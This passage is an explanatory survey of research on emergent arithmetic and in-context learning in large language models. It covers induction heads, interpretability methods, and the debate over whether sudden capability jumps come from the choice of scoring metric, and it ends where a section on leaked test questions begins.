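# Emergent arithmetic and abstract reasoning in large language models: the mechanisms proposed to explain them

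## What an emergent ability is, and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word or piece of a word from a very large amount of text. Large models can add numbers, although nobody programs them to, and can continue patterns that a prompt has shown them only once or twice. Some of these abilities seem to appear suddenly once models pass a certain size, while smaller models fail almost completely. Researchers call such abilities emergent and have tried to explain them by studying test scores across many models and by measuring what happens inside a single model.

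### The arithmetic curves of 2022

The standard example of an emergent ability comes from a set of curves in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Each curve plots test scores for one family of models against the computation used in training, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). One test, from the crowd-sourced suite BIG-Bench, covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The prompt contained two solved problems followed by a new one for the model to answer. Setting a task this way is called few-shot prompting. Doing a task from examples in the prompt, without further training to change the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

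GPT-3, a model family that OpenAI published in 2020, scored close to zero on arithmetic as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude. Its score then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Google's LaMDA family made a similar jump at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. GPT-3 began to solve four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion parameters.

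Where the jump lies depends on what counts as having the ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats figures from an earlier survey for three-digit addition alone: 1 per cent correct at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Guessing would score far below 8 per cent on three-digit sums, so the ability has begun to show at 13 billion. But 8 per cent is too low to be useful in practice, and the largest gain in these figures comes between 13 billion and 175 billion.

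The curves were striking because the pre-training loss, the average error of next-token prediction, falls smoothly as models grow. Wei and colleagues cite scaling curves for this loss that span more than seven orders of magnitude, and the smooth decline gave no sign of a jump in arithmetic. They also acknowledge that a score that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can make gradual progress look sudden.

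The models in these plots are several generations old, so the curves are of interest today for their shape. By 2025, language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

Arithmetic does not begin at a fixed model size, so size alone cannot fully explain it. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while Google's later PaLM model scored above chance with 62 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes to the architecture, including the way PaLM splits up digits, may explain this, though nobody has tested each difference separately. The format of the answer can move the threshold much further. Writing out intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" began to help fine-tuned models with eight-digit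 addition at 40 million parameters, more than three hundred times fewer than the 13 billion at which GPT-3's arithmetic scores began to rise.

### Four meanings of "emergent"

The word covers at least four different claims, and two people who disagree about emergence may be talking about different ones.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that this definition leaves out two claims the argument depends on: that the ability appears suddenly, and that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. Three-digit addition is the usual example. Each point on the curve of performance against model size is a separate, finished model, so a jump between two points does not show that any single model learned to add suddenly.

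In the second meaning, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly within one training run. Researchers look for this by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved as it trains. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues did this for 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They found that the ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next appears abruptly, early in training. It then settles at about the same level in models of very different sizes, provided they have more than one layer. This ability is clearly emergent in the second meaning but hardly in the first, because quite small models have about as much of it as large ones.

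Other writers call an ability emergent when nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Krakauer and colleagues list numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning among the abilities for which authors have made this claim. GPT-3's record scores on TriviaQA and PiQA, two question-answering benchmarks, fit the description at first sight, since the model answered from a prompt and had no training specific to those tests. Its scores there rose smoothly and predictably with size, however, and Wei and colleagues accordingly do not count them as necessarily emergent. (How much of a task the training text already contained is a dispute of its own.)

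The fourth meaning, which comes from complexity science, is the most demanding. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the term for cases where a system reorganises so that a shorter description, with fewer variables, is enough to predict what it does. For example, an engineer can predict a fluid's flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and mass, and ignore the position of every molecule. A language model would qualify if internal variables accounted for its answers without reference to the individual weights, even if its abilities never jumped. Their candidate case is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and appeared to form an internal representation of the board. OthelloGPT fails the first test because no increase in size was involved, but it may pass the fourth. This is uncertain because a later study described the internal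 model as a large bag of heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on the board representation.

The reverse case, a sudden rise in performance without emergence, is more relevant to arithmetic. A computer program that works only when complete improves suddenly when the programmer adds the last loop, but Krakauer and colleagues do not count this as emergence in their sense. If a language model's addition score rose from zero because the model acquired the last missing part, the jump would be real and well explained, but they still would not call it emergent. CSET uses a looser version of the complexity sense, in which a whole is emergent if its behaviour is hard to work out from its parts, and concludes that every ability of a neural network is emergent. That makes the term too broad to identify anything specific to arithmetic.

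The working definition that suits the evidence combines the first two meanings. An ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, or absent early in training and present later. Anyone claiming emergence therefore has to say whether they mean size or training time. It is still useful to ask whether any such ability is also emergent in the fourth sense. As Krakauer and colleagues insist, test scores cannot answer that question, which is one reason to look inside the model.

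### What happens inside a transformer

Almost all modern language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, a common tokeniser cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and from then on works on vectors, one for each position in the text.

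The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, the layer performs two additions, slightly simplified here:

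h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final stream is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers added. A researcher can remove or replace one contribution and leave the other terms alone, but later layers will then compute from a changed input.

"Attn" stands for a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes three shorter vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. Positions whose keys match better receive larger weights, and the weights add up to one. The head then adds the weighted average of the values to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys thus determine which positions the head attends to, while the values determine what it copies from them.

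A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the information held at one position without using information from any other. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. In the prompt "36+59=", for example, the two numbers start at different positions, so attention heads have to bring information about both to the position of the equals sign before an MLP layer there can combine them.

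At the last position, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole text. The loss has no separate term for arithmetic, so sums are treated like any other text.

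### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Researchers cannot tell what a particular trained network computes from its architecture alone. Most of the evidence comes from three methods, some of which support stronger conclusions than others.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal activations. For example, they might record the residual stream at the equals sign for several thousand sums and train a probe to predict the last digit of the answer. If the probe does well on new sums, the information is present at that point in an accessible form, but later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues also warn that a powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself, which in this example it could do by adding the two numbers. To guard against this, researchers keep probes simple, train the same kind of probe on random labels, and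 report how far the real accuracy exceeds that baseline. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form too complicated for it to read.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. The researcher replaces the output of a head or a layer with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the test again. If the ability disappears, the model needed that component, at least on those inputs. If the ability survives, the component may still have a role in it, because networks often have backup routes. Removing almost any component may also do some general damage, so careful experiments ablate an equal number of randomly chosen components for comparison. Amnesic probing combines ablation with probing. The researcher deletes from the activations only the direction that a probe has found, and checks whether the model performs worse.

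Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher runs "36+59=" (answer 95) and stores an activation, then runs "36+51=" (answer 87) with the stored activation replacing the corresponding one. If the answer shifts from 87 towards 95, the activation carries information that distinguishes the two sums and affects the model's output. The effect is usually measured as the share of the gap between the two runs' outputs that the patch closes, which is near 0 if the patch carries none of the difference and near 1 if it carries almost all of it.

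Patching gives causal evidence that a probe cannot, but researchers can easily read too much into it. Copying the entire residual stream at the last position after the last layer always transfers the answer, because the model has already finished computing it. Such a patch shows where the answer is, but not where the model computed it. The result also depends on which layer and position the researcher patches.

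Such experiments usually aim to find a circuit, a small set of heads and neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation. A circuit is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when researchers feed corrupted activations to everything outside it. Barez and colleagues note that few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A circuit described as "the" mechanism of an ability therefore usually leaves part of the behaviour unexplained.

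### A worked example: the induction head

The circuit researchers understand best is a simple one called the induction head. This attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Given A B C A B, it raises the probability that C comes next.

One head cannot do this alone. At the final B, the head has to attend to C because an earlier B comes right before that C. But a position's key is computed from the stream at that position, which at the start holds only its own token, so C's key does not yet contain information about the B before it. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer adds this information by copying information about each token into the position after it.

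| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Added by the previous-token head | nothing | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" | "after A" |

In the next layer, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from that position's token, B. The query matches keys marked "after B", and only position 3 has one. The head attends there, copies the token C, and adds to its logit. The circuit needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

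To identify such heads in larger models, Olsson and colleagues show the model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Because the sequence is random, it cannot have appeared in the training data. The head applies a rule that holds for any A and B, so it is a simple example of inferring a pattern from the prompt.

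Some of these heads also match patterns more abstract than repeated text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that takes part in translation between English, French and German. Another handled lines built on templates, such as a month followed by an animal, each ending in a number that labelled its template. When the label was due, this head directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines with the same template, often passing over a line that shared a word but not the pattern. After "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird". Olsson and colleagues present these heads as anecdotes, which show that an induction head can match abstract patterns but not how common this is.

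### How induction heads form

The circuit is also the clearest known case of something that appears suddenly during training. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. Before the model had seen about 2.5 billion tokens, its loss on the later token was lower by less than 0.15 nats. By about 5 billion tokens the gap had grown to roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. For large models, this increase happens within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training.

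Induction heads form in the same window. The loss curve shows a small bump there, the only one in the run. One-layer models show no induction heads, no bump and no gain. The change also affects predictions of single words. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice been followed by "Dursley" and the copying rule predicted "Dursley" again.

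Two changes happening together does not prove that one causes the other, and the authors list several reasons for caution. They had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, which makes the shared timing less informative. A third change might also have caused both, such as the model learning to make one layer build on the output of another, which would enable induction heads and perhaps much else. And apart from some runs on a different dataset, all the models read the same tokens in the same order, so the agreement between their windows is weaker evidence than 34 independent runs would be.

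Two experiments go further. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key became an adjustable mixture of the key at its own position and the key at the position before:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets the number s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The change builds the previous-token head's contribution into every attention head, so a single layer can match on the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is strong evidence that the improvement depends on the ability to match on the preceding token. It is weaker evidence about large models, where induction heads could be the minimum needed for in-context learning but only part of the full mechanism.

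In the second experiment, an ablation, removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For small models with MLP layers, the researchers considered the evidence only suggestive that induction heads are the main mechanism, and they had no ablations for their full-scale models. The results also depend heavily on how in-context learning is measured. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction benefits more from copying.

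*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later test with a random control, in which three models predicted synthetic token sequences from context. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced the accuracy of the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference. The model with 3 billion parameters lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance, so either it could reach the answer another way or the search had missed some of the heads that contributed.

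### Two questions for an explanation

Discussions of emergence tend to conflate the question of how a model computes its answer with the question of why it became able to do so only at a certain size or point in training. The induction head makes it possible to separate the two.

The circuit on A B C A B is a nearly complete answer to the first question in a two-layer model. It belongs to what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, the procedure by which a system represents and solves a problem. His other two levels are the problem being solved and the physical substrate that carries out the work. Keller and Eisenmann apply Marr's scheme to language models, but none of its three levels covers how a system acquired its procedure.

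A good answer to the first question may not answer the second. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head, or removing it from a finished model, shows that the model needs the head now, but not that the head's formation produced the ability. Testing that requires intervening on the formation itself, as the experiment with mixed keys did. Even that experiment gives only a partial answer. The need for two layers explains why ordinary one-layer models never acquire the ability, but not why a deeper model takes 2.5 billion tokens rather than half as many. Other factors evidently affect the timing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the heads form more slowly when the training context is longer, and suggests that data in which related items are clustered may speed up their formation by shortening the distance over which a head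 has to find a match.

Sometimes an answer to the first question suggests an answer to the second. Wei and colleagues note that a problem requiring a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers, which would rule out shallow models however long they trained. They also proposed building an artificial task out of several sub-tasks and testing whether a model becomes able to do the whole task as it improves at the parts. The induction circuit is about the smallest example of such a dependency, since the second head has nothing to match until the first has produced its output. Three-digit addition has more parts, and researchers must identify them before they can test whether addition becomes possible only once those parts are in place.

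## Whether the sudden jumps are real or come from the way of scoring

Looking for the missing parts of addition makes sense only if addition really improves suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the published jumps come from the scoring method. When they scored the same answers differently, the jumps disappeared.

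### From a smooth gain to an apparent jump

The argument starts from the smooth fall in loss as models grow, and supposes that the loss on the answers to a task falls smoothly too. As an illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law for a model with N parameters:

loss per token = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss falls as N grows. Since the loss is −log p, the probability p of the correct token is

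p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and this rises smoothly as well. The remaining premise concerns the score. Exact-match accuracy counts an answer only if every character is right. If an answer has n tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^n

For an answer of five tokens, the numbers are as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
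|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 7.8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 32.8% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77.4% | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent adds less than 5 points to exact-match accuracy, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent adds 26. The last column falls at a constant rate. It approximates the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

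The middle column steepens but does not jump. Producing something like the published plots also requires a much lower starting accuracy per token and models of widely spaced sizes. If, for illustration, c is 1 billion and α is −0.5, models with 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters get each token right 4, 37, 73 and 90 per cent of the time. Their exact-match scores on five-token answers are practically zero, 0.7, 21 and 61 per cent.

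A short test makes the rise look even more abrupt. With 100 questions, the score can only move in steps of 1 per cent, and a model whose true accuracy is 0.7 per cent will score exactly zero about half the time. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the apparent jumps to the scoring method, too few test questions to measure the small models, and too few large models in the plot.

### The same sums under another score

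"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method produces the jumps, using the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two two-digit numbers and added two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores rose sharply with model size for answers of four or five digits. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, they improved smoothly with size.

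The researchers then generated more test questions and scored the answers by exact match again. On both tasks, even the smallest model now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^n predicts. This second result is perhaps more persuasive, because it keeps the original score and still finds that the small models had some of the ability. However, four model sizes give limited evidence that a curve is smooth, especially when the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest.

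For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published results. They gave each combination of task, scoring method and model family in BIG-Bench an "emergence score", which compares the total change in performance with the typical change from one model size to the next. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five produced any possible jumps. In a separate list of jumps that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92 per cent came from two scoring methods, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise.

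The 92 per cent figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all tasks that use those two scores, since a very common score will account for most of the jumps whatever causes them. Re-scoring LaMDA's results avoids this problem. When the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and scored them with the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the ideal value, which is one for the correct option and zero for the others.

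Some jumps may also be plain chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about ten model families, so somebody searching through all the combinations would probably find a few sharp curves. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures multiply to roughly 90,000.)

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. The average error of small networks that compress and rebuild photographs falls smoothly as the networks grow. When the researchers instead counted the share of images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, a sudden "ability" to rebuild images appeared. Transformers that classify handwritten characters gave a similar result when they scored a point only for getting every character in a sequence right, as did an older type of network on handwritten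 digits.

These experiments prove that a score can create a jump by itself, but not that every jump in a language model arose this way. The paper explicitly does not claim that language models have no emergent abilities. The evidence supports that position better than Schaeffer's stronger statement to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

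### What partial credit measures

The formula p^n relies on token errors being independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge they are not. One missed carry, for example, can make several digits wrong. If a model gets each of five tokens right 80 per cent of the time, p^n gives 33 per cent fully correct answers. But the true figure could be anywhere from zero, if every answer contains exactly one error, to 80 per cent, if all the errors fall in the same fifth of the answers. A model could therefore improve a great deal on whole sums while its average accuracy per digit hardly changed. The roughly geometric decline in GPT-3's scores suggests that this effect is not the main explanation for the results on the sums in the experiment.

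Whether to give partial credit is also debatable. The sum 4,812 + 5,377 is 10,189. If each digit is one token, the answers 10,188 and 90,189 both have an edit distance of one from the correct answer, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 80,000. A calculator that usually gets only four digits out of five right is of little use. Exact match is therefore the right score for most purposes, and the steep part of its curve marks a real change in usefulness. Schaeffer and colleagues partly grant this, writing that the best score may depend on human preferences and that they know of no study of whether human judgement itself has a threshold.

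Edit distance can also shrink for reasons mostly unrelated to adding. A model that has learned to reply with a number of about the right length will score better than one that replies with a sentence, even if the digits are random. A smooth curve may therefore combine several kinds of progress, only some of which involve arithmetic.

Four-digit addition remains emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition for anyone who requires a usable success rate. The re-scoring undermines the further claim that the ability arrives suddenly and without warning, because someone tracking per-digit accuracy in the smaller models could have anticipated it. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

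### Why multiple-choice scores behave differently

A multiple-choice answer is usually a single choice, so p^n cannot explain a jump in multiple-choice scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, including the same three researchers) explains such jumps by the probabilities that models assign to the wrong options.

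Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other 0.6 is split evenly among three wrong options, but incorrectly if all of it goes to one. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probability the model gives to every option on each question, including the wrong ones. Averaging over many questions does not remove this difficulty, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may change the answer, depending on how close the most probable options were.

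The researchers measured how much less predictable performance becomes at each step of the scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they correlated the scores of the models in a family with the computation used to train them. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one, that share fell to about 40 per cent. Switching to the Brier score then made little difference, but switching to accuracy reduced the correlations further.

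The Brier score qualifies the 2023 argument because it is continuous but still hard to predict, since it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. The raw probability of the correct answer is the most predictable quantity, but it is not a clean measure of ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options typically rise together as models use more computation. A model can therefore become more likely to produce any of the listed answers without getting better at telling which one is right.

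### Abilities that begin at a certain loss

This problem with raw probabilities matters for the best-known evidence that some thresholds are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same architecture, tokeniser and mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.

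On all twelve benchmarks, models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, including trivia, reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These were MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice examination questions; C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese; GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems with written answers; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On MMLU, which has four options per question, accuracy stayed around 25 per cent until the loss reached that level. A further 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens each, remained close to chance on all four.

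Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if it is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. If L is the loss and η the threshold, performance above chance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f increases as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with N parameters follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the ability begins:

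N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Loss can therefore fall smoothly even if an ability appears only above a certain model size. More training data also lowers the loss, so a smaller model can reach the loss threshold if it trains for longer. This may partly explain why arithmetic appears at such different sizes in different model families. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this set-up, since losses on different texts or with different tokenisers are not comparable.

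To answer the objection about scoring, Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with two continuous scores. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose at the same threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early gain is not progress on the task. On questions with four equally common answers, a model that always answers "A" with complete confidence scores 1.5, while a model that always gives each option a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 therefore indicates ability, and the models fell below 0.75 only at the threshold.

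Du and colleagues raise the same objection to the smooth LaMDA curves of 2023. They infer from the size of the published Brier scores that these are averages over the options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model does better than these scores. An earlier study by Xia and colleagues also found smooth improvement on BIG-Bench by measuring how well models predicted the correct option. Du and colleagues reply that the models in that study were also getting better at predicting the wrong options, and that their predictions of correct and wrong options diverged only late in training.

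This is good evidence that improvement on MMLU and C-Eval starts late, but a late start is not quite a jump. Du and colleagues themselves describe performance as climbing gradually once the loss has passed the threshold, so the curve's slope changes abruptly there without a sudden rise in performance.

The evidence that the jumps are real is weaker for arithmetic. The researchers did not test GSM8K, the closest benchmark to arithmetic, with a continuous score. GSM8K requires a written answer that matches exactly, so the 2023 objection applies to it in full. Another reason for doubt is the paper's rank correlation between loss and score, which measures how reliably a lower loss goes with a higher score. It is −0.80 for MMLU, as expected if scores vary at random for much of the training, but −0.975 for GSM8K, about as strong as for reading comprehension. This suggests that the near-zero GSM8K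 scores may have been rising as the loss fell, well before the rise was visible on the plot.

### Opposite trends that cancel out

An average can also stay flat because some scores rise while others fall. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) tested 56 models from many families on multiple-choice questions sorted by difficulty. Its score, like the Brier score, squares the difference between one and the model's probability for the correct option. Unlike the Brier score, it first rescales the probabilities of the listed options to add up to one, and it ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

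On MMLU, performance on the easiest questions followed an inverted U as training computation increased, then rose again and kept rising. Performance on the hardest questions followed a U, falling before it rose. The two trends roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat. Once performance on the easy questions began to rise again, both groups were improving and the average rose sharply. Wu and Lo placed this point by eye at about 3 × 10²² FLOPs for MMLU, 6 × 10²² for the BIG-Bench arithmetic task and 2 × 10²³ for a set of questions in Persian.

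Three models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same text in the same order, illustrate the pattern. One easy question is what people make from cacao seeds. The 70-million-parameter model gave chocolate a probability of 0.37, the 160-million model 0.71 and the 1-billion model 0.32. A hard question is how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80 per cent. The same three models gave the correct answer, 7, probabilities of 0.17, 0.04 and 0.08 respectively.

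Wu and Lo suggest that mid-sized models go wrong on hard questions because they learn to solve a simpler task, such as answering a question as if it did not contain the word "not". In their example, which asks where heat does not flow, smaller models favoured an option that would be right without the "not", but they gave another wrong option just as much probability. For easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error rises and then falls again as the network grows.

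The opposing trends could reflect guessing habits more than difficulty, because a question counts as easy if the models below the threshold did well on it. One of the "easiest" asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would know. If small models share a bias towards certain options, questions whose correct answer matches the bias will look easy and the rest will look hard. As the bias grows and then fades with scale, the two groups will move in opposite directions even if no model knows any of the answers. The trends would still cancel each other out. Three tasks without jumps did not show the opposing trends, which fits either explanation.

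Wu and Lo also used the split to forecast jumps. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard groups, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On MMLU this predicted the rise, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. However, they chose the form of the curves after seeing the shapes in the data, and more flexible curves forecast badly, so the method has not yet been shown to predict a jump that nobody has seen.

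### The jumps that remain

The most informative result for arithmetic is in an appendix to Wu and Lo's paper. Their main score and a variant are both continuous and differ only in whether they rescale the probabilities of the listed options. Scores on the arithmetic task still rise sharply with rescaling, but without it the rise is gradual and the opposing trends disappear. MMLU scores rise sharply either way. Wu and Lo prefer the rescaled score because it follows accuracy more closely, but that is also a reason to expect it to reproduce the jumps in accuracy.

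| Task | Usual score | Finer score | Does the sharp change survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, written answers (GPT-3) | Sharp rise | Smooth under token edit distance | No |
| BIG-Bench arithmetic, listed options (56 models) | Sharp rise | Sharp with rescaled probabilities, gradual with raw ones | Depends on the score |
| Questions in Persian (56 models) | Sharp rise | Gradual with both | No |
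| MMLU | Chance, then improvement | Same pattern under all the scores that exclude mere guessing | Yes |
| C-Eval | Chance, then improvement | Same pattern | Yes, as a late start |
| GSM8K | Near zero, then improvement | Not tested | Open |

When the scoring method changes, the sudden jumps persist most clearly on broad examinations, which mix knowledge from dozens of subjects, and disappear most clearly on the written sums that made emergence famous. An account of how models learn to add therefore doesn't need to explain a jump at 13 billion parameters. It does need to explain why accuracy per digit rises at all, because the choice of score can't account for that.

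A good fit to p^n could mean that the jumps come from the scoring or that they are real. If a sum needs n component skills and a model has each with probability p, the chance that it has all of them is also p^n, so the curve has the same shape. Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring the skills separately from the sums.

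## What it means that an ability was not explicitly trained

Accuracy per digit might rise simply because the training text contains arithmetic and a larger model can store more of it. Books and web pages contain many sums, price lists, tables and worked solutions. When researchers write that a model learned to add "without explicit training", they usually mean that nobody trained it on arithmetic as a separate task, and rarely that its training text contained no arithmetic.

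Krakauer and colleagues contrast language models with a quartz crystal, whose electrical properties come from simple atoms bonding together, without anyone designing them. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts all of its parts to fit complex material that people have already written. Good arithmetic from such a system is therefore weak evidence of emergence until someone works out how much of the ability came from that material.

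### Sums in the training text

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) measured how closely a model's accuracy at arithmetic correlates with how often the numbers appear in its training text. They tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models, all from the research group EleutherAI. The training text for these models, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so the researchers could count how often each number occurs in it. They then gave the models addition and multiplication problems in which the first number was below 100 and the second between 1 and 50, and compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

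With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9 per cent of the multiplications right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems that began with a frequent number than on those that began with a rare one. It must therefore have solved more than three-quarters of the first group and fewer than a quarter of the second. For addition, it scored 88.2 per cent overall, and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the numbers counted as rare occur in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

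Part of the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers is probably due to difficulty, since the most common numbers are likely to include 1, 2 and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for gaps between neighbouring numbers. GPT-J scored more than 20 points higher on products with 24 than on products with 23, which appears less often in the training text.

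The gap also doesn't prove that GPT-J was recalling answers. Training has more opportunities to refine the model's internal vectors for frequent numbers, so a model that calculated its answers might still do better with 24 than with 23. Razeghi and colleagues came closer to testing recall by counting how often the first number appears within a few words of the correct answer. Sorting the problems this way widened the gap to 89.9 points for multiplication but only to 21.9 for addition. After eight examples, GPT-J converted both common and rare numbers of decades into years nearly perfectly, a task that only requires putting a zero at the end.

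These results describe models from 2021, but researchers still account for the effect. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning on invented facts, treats number frequency as a necessary control in any comparison of numerical answers. Outsiders cannot repeat the count if a model's developer keeps the training text private.

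### Leaked test questions

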